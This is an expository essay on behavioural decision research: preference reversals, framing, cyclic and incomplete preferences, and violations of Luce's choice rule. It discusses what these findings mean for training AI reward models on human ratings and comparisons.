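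Slovic and his colleagues later generalised this idea as scale compatibility, which means that a feature gets more weight in a judgement when it is in the same units as the answer. When people set a price, the prize is already in dollars, but converting a probability into dollars takes effort and introduces error. Asking for a price also draws attention to the money.

If this is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. When Slovic and two colleagues replaced cash prizes with ones such as a week's pass to the local cinemas or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals should also occur without gambling, as long as one feature of the options is in dollars. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, they took the earlier payment 74% of the time. But when they stated the smallest immediate payment they would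 accept in exchange for each, they priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

Choices have their own bias, called the prominence effect. In a 1975 study, Slovic asked people to adjust pairs of options, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until they found the two equally good. When the same people later chose between the matched options, they tended to take the one that was better on the more important attribute, rather than choosing at random.

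Changing the question can greatly change which option people favour. In a problem about road safety, one programme saved more lives than another but cost more for each life saved. When people chose between the two, 67% picked the one that saved more lives, at a cost of $55 million. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who answers that the more expensive programme would have to cost $40 million must think it is worse than the other at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of these respondents favoured the programme that saved more lives.

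Slovic and his colleagues suggest that a choice lets people rely on a single reason that is easy to defend, such as saving more lives, whereas people filling in a missing number have to decide how much money a life is worth. The result matters for public policy because governments value things that have no market price by surveying people about what they would pay for them. In one experiment, people chose between better air quality and a better computer, and also put a price on each. Of these people, 41% chose better air quality but put a higher price on the computer.

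### Attempts to make reversals disappear

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics. They listed 13 possible flaws, including weak incentives, bargaining habits that might inflate selling prices, and the presence of psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly. The reversals persisted even when Grether and Plott paid participants for their decisions, let them say they were indifferent, and ran the sessions themselves. Other economists also found reversals when they raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of the participant, though in one case at a somewhat lower rate.

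Markets had more effect on reversals. Slovic reports that Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu in 1990, and later James Cox and Grether, eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, paired market tasks with individual ones to study the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, describe Cox and Grether's result more cautiously, as a reduction. A market alone is not always enough. Two earlier experiments let people trade bets or exploited their inconsistencies for money, and still found reversals.

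In 1996, Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis as an explanation. He thought that people have coherent preferences but respond impulsively in unfamiliar situations, and need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they want. On this view, early experiments on gambles recorded people's first attempts, and the later market experiments came closer to their real preferences.

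The market results fit Plott's hypothesis, but the penalty for inconsistency could also explain them. Someone who loses money each time her prices contradict her choices has a reason to make them agree, whether or not she has learned anything about what she wants. She could lower her price for the long shot or choose it more often, and either change would reduce her losses. To support Plott's view, the experiments would have to show that people with different starting points and different training settle on the same ranking. His hypothesis also gives little reason to expect coherent preferences in decisions that people make once or twice, such as whether to have an operation, because they get no practice.

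### Whether random error explains reversals

People often give different answers to the same question on different days, so some reversals must be slips. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether slips could explain all of them. They assumed that a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and that she sometimes misreports her preference when choosing and sometimes when pricing. They then looked for the value of p that would produce the observed mixture of answers. In the first experiment, p × (1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. The nearest possible value is p = 0.5, which would make reversals equally common in both directions. Of all responses, 42.5% were reversals in the predicted direction and 3.1% in the other.

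Later researchers questioned that test's assumption that pricing errors are equally likely whichever bet a person truly prefers. A student who is unsure what the bets are worth can't sensibly ask more than $4 for the safe bet, but could ask up to $16 for the long shot. Uncertainty alone could therefore lead students to price the long shot above the safe bet more often than the reverse.

Loomes and Pogrebna show how random variation in choices can look systematic too. A group of 100 people might choose a safe bet over a long shot half of the time, the long shot over a certain sum of cash 27% of the time, and the cash over the safe bet 93% of the time. Each person's chance of making all three choices, which form a cycle, is 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.93, or about 12.6%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.73 × 0.07, or about 2.6%. An experimenter would see about 12 or 13 cycles in one direction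 and two or three in the other, and might conclude that people have intransitive preferences, even though these figures are compatible with transitive underlying preferences.

Collins and James tested how much of the reversal effect such variation can explain. Their 60 participants priced bets in money, as in the earlier studies, and also did a version of the task with answers in probabilities. In that version, they started with a sum of cash and said what chance of winning a prize would make them willing to give up the cash. The usual kind of reversal occurred in 45% of cases with money prices and 17% with probabilities. Collins and James then fitted a statistical model of random choice to each person's answers. It predicted a rate of 23% for the probability task, so random variation could account for the reversals there. For money prices it predicted only 21%, less than half the observed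 rate. Both the form of the question and random error seem to contribute to reversals.

When people answered in probabilities, their preferences reversed less often, but they contradicted themselves more often in another way, by valuing a bet above one that offered the same prize with a better chance. Collins and James conclude that an experimenter can reduce reversals simply by finding a pricing method that matches choice better. They also estimated how cautious each person was about risk, and found that someone who seemed cautious under one method did not reliably seem cautious under another. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a single measurement of a person's attitude to risk to predict her decisions elsewhere.

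### The disease problem

The best-known test of description invariance is a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. With the certain option, 400 people would die. With the gamble, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

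Each participant saw only one version, so the experiment couldn't show directly whether anyone's answer would change. But support for the certain option was 72% in one group and 22% in the other, so if the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have answered differently had they read the other version. The rest may have had a preference that the wording didn't affect.

In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the problem with more than 6,000 participants across 36 samples. The change of wording again moved people towards the gamble, but the effect was about half its original size, so it may be smaller than it first appeared.

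Critics have questioned whether the two descriptions are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel pointed out that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, since it leaves the fate of the other 400 open. "400 people will die" has no such hopeful reading. Readers who understand the options this way think the two descriptions refer to different outcomes, so it isn't inconsistent for them to choose differently. The objection applies to this problem and others like it, but not to the reversals between choices and prices, where people saw the same bets with the same numbers.

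### Whether a preference exists before the question

Many psychologists drew a more radical conclusion from this research: people often have no ranking until someone asks for one. Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated this in 1990 with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, which corresponds to the view that people have preferences and report them with some error. The second says he calls them as they are, which corresponds to the view that people know their preferences directly. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which corresponds to the view that people construct a preference when asked, in a way that depends on the question. Slovic holds this third view.

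Reversals alone don't prove that people construct their preferences when asked, as Slovic concludes. People could have definite preferences and report them with error, just as two faulty thermometers can disagree about a patient who has a definite temperature. For example, reversals would still occur if people's choices revealed their preferences but the prices they gave distorted them. Slovic's conclusion also requires showing that no method has a better claim than the others to measure preferences people already had.

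Loomes and Pogrebna's results give some reason to trust choices, since the values they inferred from repeated choices mostly agreed with people's direct choices between the bets. But all of these answers came from the same kind of question, so their agreement may show only that people choose consistently, and prices were regular too. The road safety problem also raises doubt, because choosing there seems to have exaggerated the importance of a single attribute. Slovic and his colleagues warn that the word "overpricing" does not imply that choices show a person's true preference.

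Still, people's answers are not arbitrary. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, participants chose the safe bet rather than £4 in 92% of cases, but rather than £12 in only 13%, with a steady decline in between. They evidently cared about the money and the odds before anyone asked, but they may have lacked a fixed rate for trading one against the other. This fits Thoma's suggestion that people have stable attitudes to features of options but not to whole options. If so, the question matters little when one bet has a bigger prize and better odds, because nearly every method will rank that bet first, but it may determine much of the answer when the options trade money against lives.

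The thesis is therefore most plausible for hard decisions. Slovic applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, surgical treatments and environmental policies. People take shortcuts in such decisions. They may rely on the most prominent attribute or ignore what the options have in common, and different questions encourage different shortcuts.

If people construct these preferences, whoever asks the question helps shape the answer. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about informed consent, in which a doctor supplies the facts and leaves the decision to the patient. MacLean thinks that if the doctor's way of presenting the options shapes what the patient wants, she must also help him form a preference without imposing her own. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic took a similar view of environmental surveys, recommending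 that survey designers work as architects, who help people build a defensible set of values, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover values that are already there. Their method breaks a decision into its separate aims and asks people to weigh each one. It may produce better-considered answers, but a different method might produce different ones.

### Ratings and rankings of AI outputs

AI developers can ask annotators to choose the better of two answers or to score each one. Developers sometimes treat the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. This assumes procedure invariance, meaning that annotators would also pick that answer if asked to choose between the two.

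Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and direct comparisons of the same answers reveal the same preferences. The preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with those from comparisons about 60% of the time, both for human annotators and for an AI model that did the same task. Some of this disagreement may come from the coarse seven-point rating scale, since an annotator can give two answers the same score and still think one is slightly better. But the annotators also seemed to value different things in the two tasks. They gave higher ratings to denser answers, and put more weight on accuracy when they compared answers directly. This resembles the prominence effect, if annotators consider accuracy the most important attribute.

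The difference carried over to the trained models. Evaluators favoured the model trained on comparisons over the one trained on ratings when they compared answers directly, but not when they rated them. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same kind of question may therefore get a good result that depends partly on the question, and she won't see this unless she also asks in another way.

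## Whether preferences are complete and transitive

A developer can avoid conflicts between different kinds of questions by asking only one kind, such as which of two answers is better, but the replies still might not form a ranking. An annotator's preferences could run in a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. She could also have no preference between two answers and pick one only because she has to. These two cases are hard to tell apart, because an annotator who must always choose can't say she has no preference.

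### Tversky's gambles

Amos Tversky suspected that a sensible way of choosing could produce cyclic preferences. Suppose an employer cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are imprecise. He picks the applicant with the higher IQ if the difference is more than 3 points, and otherwise the one with more experience. Xavier has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Yasmin 123 and four years, and Zoe 126 and two years. The employer prefers Xavier to Yasmin and Yasmin to Zoe for their experience, but Zoe to Xavier for her intelligence.

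Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce the same pattern with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each prize as a number but each probability only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these differences when comparing neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the larger prize. Between a and e, the difference in probability would be too large to ignore, so they would choose e.

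Tversky gave 18 Harvard students a preliminary test and kept the eight who seemed to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of these cases statistically significant. Another student described the rule he was following almost exactly as Tversky had predicted it. When asked whether the rule might lead to intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

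Tversky selected his participants to find out whether anyone could reliably produce cycles, so the experiment doesn't measure how common cycles are.

### Preferences that vary without forming a cycle

Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if he chose it more than half of the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that this definition can produce a cycle even if the person never has cyclical preferences. They imagine a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. The places are the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C), and she teaches in a different building each day:

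| Day | Her ranking, closest first |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

She prefers A to B on Mondays and Fridays, B to C on Mondays and Wednesdays, and C to A on Wednesdays and Fridays. If the student offers each pair equally often on each day, she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two times in three each. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her ranking is transitive every day. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in 1785. If three people each held one of these rankings, their majority decisions would form the same cycle.

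Regenwetter and his colleagues therefore use a mixture model, in which a person may have a different ranking each time she chooses, as long as every ranking is transitive. The probability that she chooses A over B is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. This allows a lot of variation, but not every pattern of choices. Suppose another professor chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Her ranking can fail to place A above B at most 10% of the time, and fail to place B above C at most another 10%. It must therefore place A above B above C at least 80% of the time, so she must choose A over C at least that often. In general, the model requires that

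P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1

If the second professor chose A over C only 70% of the time, the sum would be 1.1 and no mixture of transitive rankings could explain her choices. She would still pass Tversky's test, since her majority choices follow the order A, B, C.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of his eight students broke at least one of the limits, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in each of three sets of gambles: Tversky's originals in 2007 dollars, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student significantly violated the model in both cash sets, and nobody did so in the third. The test was fairly sensitive, since it rejected the mixture model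 for about 77% of simulated data sets generated from patterns outside it.

Other researchers also failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern, according to *Risky decision making* (2016). But the mixture model's good fit doesn't prove that people's preferences are transitive at every moment. Regenwetter and his colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain the same choices.

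Cycles also appear more often with some options than others. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox, which three simple lotteries can illustrate. Each pays one of three sums with equal probability:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- C pays $3, $5 or $7.

Lotteries A, B and C each pay $5 on average. But when A and B are played separately, A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations. B pays more than C equally often, as does C compared with A. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle, taking A over B, B over C, and C over A. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, cycles were the most common pattern for some sets of lotteries, even after they considered random variation as an explanation.

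People can have cyclical preferences, but the evidence that they often do is weak. This is only partly reassuring, because the mixture model keeps preferences transitive by letting them change from one choice to the next. An AI system that scheduled the professor's meetings from her past choices would infer that she likes the three places equally. To serve her well, it would need to take into account where she was teaching. If a person's rankings vary for no reason that anyone can identify, transitivity does not help a system decide which ranking to satisfy.

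### Choices under a budget

Economists also test whether choices fit a single ranking by giving people a series of budgets at different prices and looking for contradictions in what they buy. For example, a participant might divide her budget between two accounts, x and y, knowing that a computer will randomly pick one account and pay her the points in it.

At first a point in y costs twice as much as a point in x, so she can afford 100 points in x, 50 in y or a mixture. She takes 20 in x and 40 in y. Then the prices switch, and she takes 40 in x and 20 in y. In each round, the bundle she took in the other round would have cost only 80% of her budget. Her first choice therefore implies that she prefers the first bundle to the second, and her second choice implies the opposite.

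The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids contradictory choices. If a person's choices show, directly or through a chain of choices, that she likes bundle A at least as much as bundle B, then she must never choose B when A is cheaper. Afriat showed that a utility function can explain her choices if and only if they satisfy this axiom.

A single inconsistent pair of choices is enough to violate GARP, so researchers also measure how serious the violations are. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction by which one can multiply all the budgets to make the contradictions disappear. In the example the index is 0.8. If each budget had been 20% smaller, neither bundle would have cost less than the budget from which she chose the other. One interpretation is that she wasted up to a fifth of her money by choosing inconsistently.

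In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran this experiment online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person divided 25 budgets between two accounts. The average score was 0.881, so the budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions in people's choices. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, although they faced a harder test with 50 budgets. In the Dutch sample, older people scored 5.1 percentage points below younger people, and people with low incomes scored 3.3 points below those with high incomes.

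The scores also predicted household wealth. Among households with similar incomes and education, wealth was 15–19% higher when the person who managed the finances scored one standard deviation higher. This is a correlation, but it remained after controlling for several other explanations, which suggests that the test measures more than how carefully people used the mouse during the test.

But a high score does not mean someone chose well. A participant who put everything in account x every time would score a perfect 1, even though x was often the more expensive account and both were equally likely to pay. Choi and colleagues checked for such mistakes by combining each person's choices with a mirror image of them, in which the accounts were swapped. Someone who cares only about the money should be just as consistent in the combined data, but the average score fell to 0.733.

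Perfect consistency is rare even in the laboratory. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided budgets among three assets, two of which had unknown probabilities of paying. Only 20 (13%) satisfied GARP exactly, meaning that a utility function could explain all their choices. But more than two-thirds had efficiency scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect consistency, even on a stricter version of the test. A utility function is therefore a reasonable approximation to how most of these people divided small sums of money. The tests can't detect incomplete preferences, because participants had to choose a bundle from every budget, whether or not they preferred it to the others.

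### The small-improvement argument

Suppose that a woman has two job offers, one as a park ranger at $60,000 a year and one as a translator. She has thought about both and doesn't prefer either. She might like them equally, or there might be a gap in her preferences. Philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used a simple test to distinguish these cases, which is to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the matter. If the ranger job paid $61,000, she would prefer it to the same job at $60,000, but she might still not prefer it to the translator job. The argument then runs as follows:

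1. She does not prefer the ranger job at $60,000 to the translator job, or the translator job to it.
2. She prefers the ranger job at $61,000 to the ranger job at $60,000.
3. She does not prefer the ranger job at $61,000 to the translator job.
4. If she liked the translator job and the ranger job at $60,000 equally, she would prefer anything better than one of them to the other.
5. Therefore, she does not like them equally, and her preferences have a gap.

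The fourth premise follows from transitivity. For example, someone who is exactly indifferent between two £10 notes will prefer either note plus a penny to the other note alone. Critics of the argument mostly reject the first and third premises.

One objection is that the woman does have a preference but doesn't know what it is. She may not have imagined ten years of translating vividly enough to notice that she would hate it. This is plausible in many cases, and if it is right, more information or reflection would settle the question. It is less plausible if she has tried both jobs and understands them well. The objection also depends on what a preference is. If a preference is a judgement she has reached about the two jobs, as Hausman thinks, she can't have one before she has reached it. A hidden preference makes more sense if a preference is a disposition to choose.

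The philosopher John Broome developed another objection, that the comparison is vague. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and there may be no exact salary at which the ranger job becomes better than the translator job. The translator job is clearly better if the ranger job pays $30,000, and the ranger job is clearly better if it pays $150,000. For salaries in between, on this view, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that she prefers one of them. If so, the first premise is not quite true, and she has no definite gap.

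An AI system could help the woman discover a preference she already has. But if the comparison is vague, asking her more questions won't reveal an exact salary at which her preference changes, and any exact figure the system reports will be made up. Vagueness therefore poses much the same problem for a developer as a gap in her preferences.

### Evidence of gaps in the laboratory

Gaps in people's preferences are hard to observe because psychologists and economists usually infer preferences from choices. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) treats preference reversals as indirect evidence of gaps, on the grounds that people are more easily led to different answers when they have no clear preference. But reversals could also come from errors in pricing, so researchers have looked for more direct tests.

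Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, used a laboratory version of the small-improvement test. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Urn A held 100 balls in known proportions. All were red in the first decision, and five more were black in each later decision, until all were black in the 21st. In each decision, participants could pick an urn or a middle option labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", which let a fair random device choose for them.

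Suppose a participant who wins by drawing a red ball is indifferent between urn B and an urn A with 50 red balls. She should then prefer an urn A with 55 red balls to urn B, and urn B to an urn A with 45, so she should choose the middle option at most once. About half of the participants chose it several times. They may have thought that urn B could contain, say, anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, and so been unable to rank it against any urn A in that range.

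In the 2015 version, Cettolin and Riedl also tested whether people ignore small differences. They replaced the unknown urn with a certain payment, and almost nobody chose the middle option more than once, which suggests that carelessness did not produce the original result. Some people may instead have complete preferences but like to let chance decide, because it protects them against betting everything on an unfavourable unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl's 2019 article adds an experiment to distinguish this explanation from incomplete preferences. The original result shows that the simplest models of complete preferences fail for about half of the participants, but not that all of those participants had incomplete preferences.

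Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say directly that they could not compare two gambles. Participants had a reason to be honest because the researchers estimated their preferences from their answers and paid them according to the estimates. In the May 2022 draft, 39% of participants said they could not compare at least some gambles, which was different from being indifferent between them. These gaps were about as common when the probabilities were known as when they were unknown, so most seem to come from imprecise tastes rather than from the uncertainty about the odds that Cettolin and Riedl had studied.

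A later version of the paper adds that participants reported gaps infrequently and gave more inconsistent answers when they had to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti also found indirect signs of gaps in up to 98% of participants. That figure is much less certain than the 39% because it depends on counting inconsistent answers as evidence of gaps, and people can be inconsistent for other reasons.

Forcing people to choose can make a gap in their preferences look like a cycle. The woman with two job offers might pick the translator job over the ranger job paying $61,000, and on another day pick the ranger job paying $60,000 over the translator job. Since she prefers $61,000 to $60,000 for the same work, the three choices form a cycle, even though her preferences aren't cyclical. This is one reason Regenwetter and his colleagues recommend that experimenters stop forcing people to choose when testing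 transitivity.

### Whether gaps can be exploited

In the money pump argument, a stamp collector with cyclical preferences can lose money indefinitely. Some decision theorists argue in a similar way that rational preferences must be complete as well as transitive.

Suppose the woman holds the ranger offer at $61,000. An agent offers to exchange it for the translator job. She has no preference between them, so she may agree. The agent then offers her the ranger job at $60,000 in exchange for the translator job. She has no preference between these either, so she may agree again. If she does, she has lost $1,000 a year without ever accepting a job she considered worse than the one she held.

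This money pump is weaker than the stamp dealer's. The collector wants to make every trade, whereas the woman could just as well refuse. Her losses are also limited. If she clearly prefers the translator job once the ranger job pays less than $50,000, she will stop trading at that point, and the agent can take at most $11,000 a year from her.

She can also avoid the loss entirely by remembering her past choices and refusing any option she considers worse than one she has already given up. If she has exchanged the ranger job at $61,000 for the translator job, she will turn down the ranger job at $60,000 but can still accept it at $62,000. This rule doesn't require her to decide which career is better.

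One objection to the rule is that it makes her choice depend on the past. Another woman with the same preferences, who had only held the translator offer, could accept the ranger job at $60,000. Both women face the same two futures, and many decision theorists think a rational choice should depend only on the future. A defender can answer that the first woman has a reason to refuse that the second lacks, because accepting would complete a series of trades that left her worse off than doing nothing. Critics may also say that someone who follows the rule behaves as if her preferences were complete. That may be true within any one series of offers, but the ranking she seems to have depends on which offers came first, so she didn't have that ranking all along.

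The argument therefore doesn't prove that a rational person must have complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system can also avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility, and that developers could build AI tools whose preferences are only locally coherent. If so, a developer need not fill in the gaps in a person's preferences just to keep the system that serves her from being exploited.

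### Training without a single score

A reward model that gives every answer one score cannot represent cyclic or incomplete preferences. Some researchers therefore train general preference models, which take two answers at once and estimate the probability that people prefer the first. Such a model can learn that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But then there may be no best answer, so the developer needs another way to decide what the language model should produce.

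Nash learning from human feedback borrows a solution from game theory. It treats two language models as players in a game, which a player wins when people prefer its answer. Training aims for a strategy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

π* = arg max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>π′</sub> P(π ≻ π′)

Because the game is symmetric, such a strategy wins at least half the time against any opponent. It may involve choosing at random among several answers, as a good player does in rock, paper, scissors.

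Suppose ten annotators rank three answers. Four rank them A, B, C, four rank them C, A, B, and two rank them B, C, A. Each annotator's preferences are transitive, but 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If a developer fits the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, A gets the highest score, followed by C and then B. The reward model predicts that people will choose A over C about 57% of the time, but they actually choose C 60% of the time. A language model that maximises this reward will always give answer A.

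The Nash solution gives C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. Against an opponent that always answers A, it wins 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 50% of the time, and it also wins 50% against B and against C. No strategy beats it, whereas C beats a model that always answers A. It is less clear whether the Nash solution is better for users. The reward model scores A highest because A beats B by a large margin and loses to C by a small one, which is a reasonable argument for A. The Nash solution gives B a fifth of the time, although eight of the ten annotators prefer A to B.

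In this example, the cycle comes entirely from pooling the annotators' answers. The percentages alone could not show this, because ten people with cyclical preferences could produce the same figures. To tell the difference, a developer would need the same annotators to compare all three pairs. Even then, a cycle in one person's answers might come from preferences that change between comparisons, so the developer would also have to repeat the questions, as Tversky did.

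The experiments on gambles make pooling and variation more likely explanations than stable individual cycles. But answers from a language model differ in many more respects than the gambles, which differ in only two. An annotator might use a rule like the employer's, choosing the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is large and the better-written one when it is small. Her choices could then form a cycle without any pooling or change in her preferences. Separating the causes matters because they call for different responses. Disagreement between annotators raises the question of how to weigh different people's interests, which a cycle in one person's preferences does not.

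General preference models don't solve the problem of gaps, because a probability of 50% could mean that annotators like two answers equally, that they can't compare them, or that half of them strongly prefer each one. To record gaps, a developer would have to let annotators say that they can't compare the answers, and use a model that can leave answers unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest utilities made up of several numbers instead of one. For example, a model could score answers separately for honesty and kindness, and rank one answer above another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. A blunt, accurate answer and a gentle, evasive one would then remain unranked, and the system would have to ask the user which she wanted or use some other rule to choose.

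## Whether one option or attribute can be valued apart from the others

A reward model gives each answer its own score, and some systems also score attributes such as honesty and kindness separately. The first practice assumes that an answer's value doesn't depend on which other options are on offer, and the second assumes that an attribute's value doesn't depend on the answer's other attributes. The second assumption can fail even when a person has a complete and transitive ranking of whole answers.

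### Luce's rule and the two buses

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Each option i has a positive value v(i), and the probability that a person chooses it from a menu S is its share of the menu's total value:

P(i | S) = v(i) / Σ<sub>j∈S</sub> v(j)

Under Luce's rule, if driving to work has a value of 2 and the train a value of 1, a commuter drives two days in three. If she then buys a bicycle, also valued at 1, she drives half the time and takes the train a quarter of the time. The ratio of driving to taking the train is still 2:1, as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires. Luce showed that any model of choice with this property is equivalent to his rule, as *Choosing to Rank* (2018) explains. The Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry formulas are versions of this rule.

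The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's rule in 1960 with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers turned into one about buses. Suppose that half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The car and the red bus must have equal values, and the blue bus should have the same value as the red one, so Luce's rule predicts that a third of commuters will use each. But a new colour of bus gives drivers no reason to stop driving, so half of the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each bus. The ratio of drivers to red bus passengers would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, although under Luce's rule adding an option cannot change that ratio.

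Nothing is wrong with these commuters' preferences. Half of them prefer driving, half prefer the bus, and none care what colour the bus is. The rule fails because its values contain no information about which options are alike.

AI answers have the same problem, because a language model can produce any number of nearly identical answers. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer short ones. If they compare one of each, a reward model will fit their choices by scoring the detailed answer 0.85 higher. If they instead choose the best of four answers, three of which are detailed and nearly identical, the annotators who like detail will split their choices among those three. Each detailed answer will get about 23% of the choices, and the short answer will get 30%. The reward model will then score the short answer 0.25 higher than each detailed one, although most annotators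 like it least.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this reversal with a standard reward model and answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote the shorter answers and GPT-4 the more informative ones. When each query contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher, even though the experiment assumed that a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. The problem is much smaller when annotators compare two answers at a time, as they usually do, but Xu and colleagues found that two less common training algorithms go wrong even then.

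Comparing answers in pairs doesn't completely remove the influence of other options, because the reward model fits all the comparisons in a dataset together. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model trained with RLHF on data covering two answers gave the one the majority preferred. Adding a third answer to the data made the trained model switch almost entirely to the other of the original two. As a partial safeguard, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes requiring that adding a near-copy of an existing answer barely changes the learned scores.

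### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Psychologists and marketing researchers have identified three main ways in which adding an option changes how people choose between the others.

The attraction effect occurs when a new option makes a similar but better one more popular. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, produced it with a safe bet with a 73% chance of $12 and a risky bet with a 28% chance of $33. Some participants could also choose a decoy, a 28% chance of $30. The decoy is plainly worse than the risky bet but not the safe one, which pays less. Adding it increased the share of people who chose the risky bet from 21% to 37%.

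The compromise effect is the tendency to choose an option more often when a new option makes it the middle one. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two Minolta cameras that cost about $170 and $240, and half chose each. They offered another group the same two cameras and a third at about $470. Of this group, 57% chose the middle camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive.

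In the similarity effect, as in the bus example, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this effect in a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated up to four chatbot answers on one screen. They treated the highest-rated answer as the person's choice. The clearest case involved two versions of one model, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1. When both were on the screen, the odds that people chose an unrelated model's answer over a given version's were about 50% higher than when that version appeared without a closely related model. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 8% to 99%, and other pairs of related models showed no clear effect.

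The similarity effect violates Luce's rule, but a group of people with fixed rankings can produce it, as the commuters do. The attraction effect is harder to reconcile with fixed rankings, because if nobody's ranking changes, a decoy can take people away from the existing bets but can't move anyone from the safe bet to the risky one. Even the mixture model of Regenwetter and his colleagues, which lets a person's ranking vary from one choice to the next, doesn't allow an option's share to grow when another option is added, unless the addition changes the mixture of rankings.

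Chance could explain why the middle camera's share rose from 50% to 57%, since each group had only about 100 people. The fall in the cheapest camera's share from 50% to 22% is harder to explain. If buyers had fixed rankings, nearly everyone who chose the most expensive camera would have had to prefer the cheapest one to the middle one, which is an odd order. But the buyers may have treated the range of prices as information about what a decent camera costs. A sensible person may have a reason to let the available options affect a choice, as Sen's dinner guest did with the last apple.

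### Whether the attraction effect survives realistic options

Most experiments on the attraction effect described products with two numbers each, such as a toaster oven's ratings for durability and ease of cleaning. Frederick and his colleagues doubted that the effect would occur in ordinary shopping, where people can see or taste what they are choosing. They ran 19 studies, each with 68 to 681 participants, using options such as fruit, jelly beans, hotel rooms shown in photographs and drinks that people could sample. None showed an attraction effect. Adding a mouldy orange did not make a fresh one more popular, and adding diluted grape Kool-Aid reduced the share choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%. Frederick and his colleagues also failed to replicate five earlier studies that had found the effect with more realistic options.

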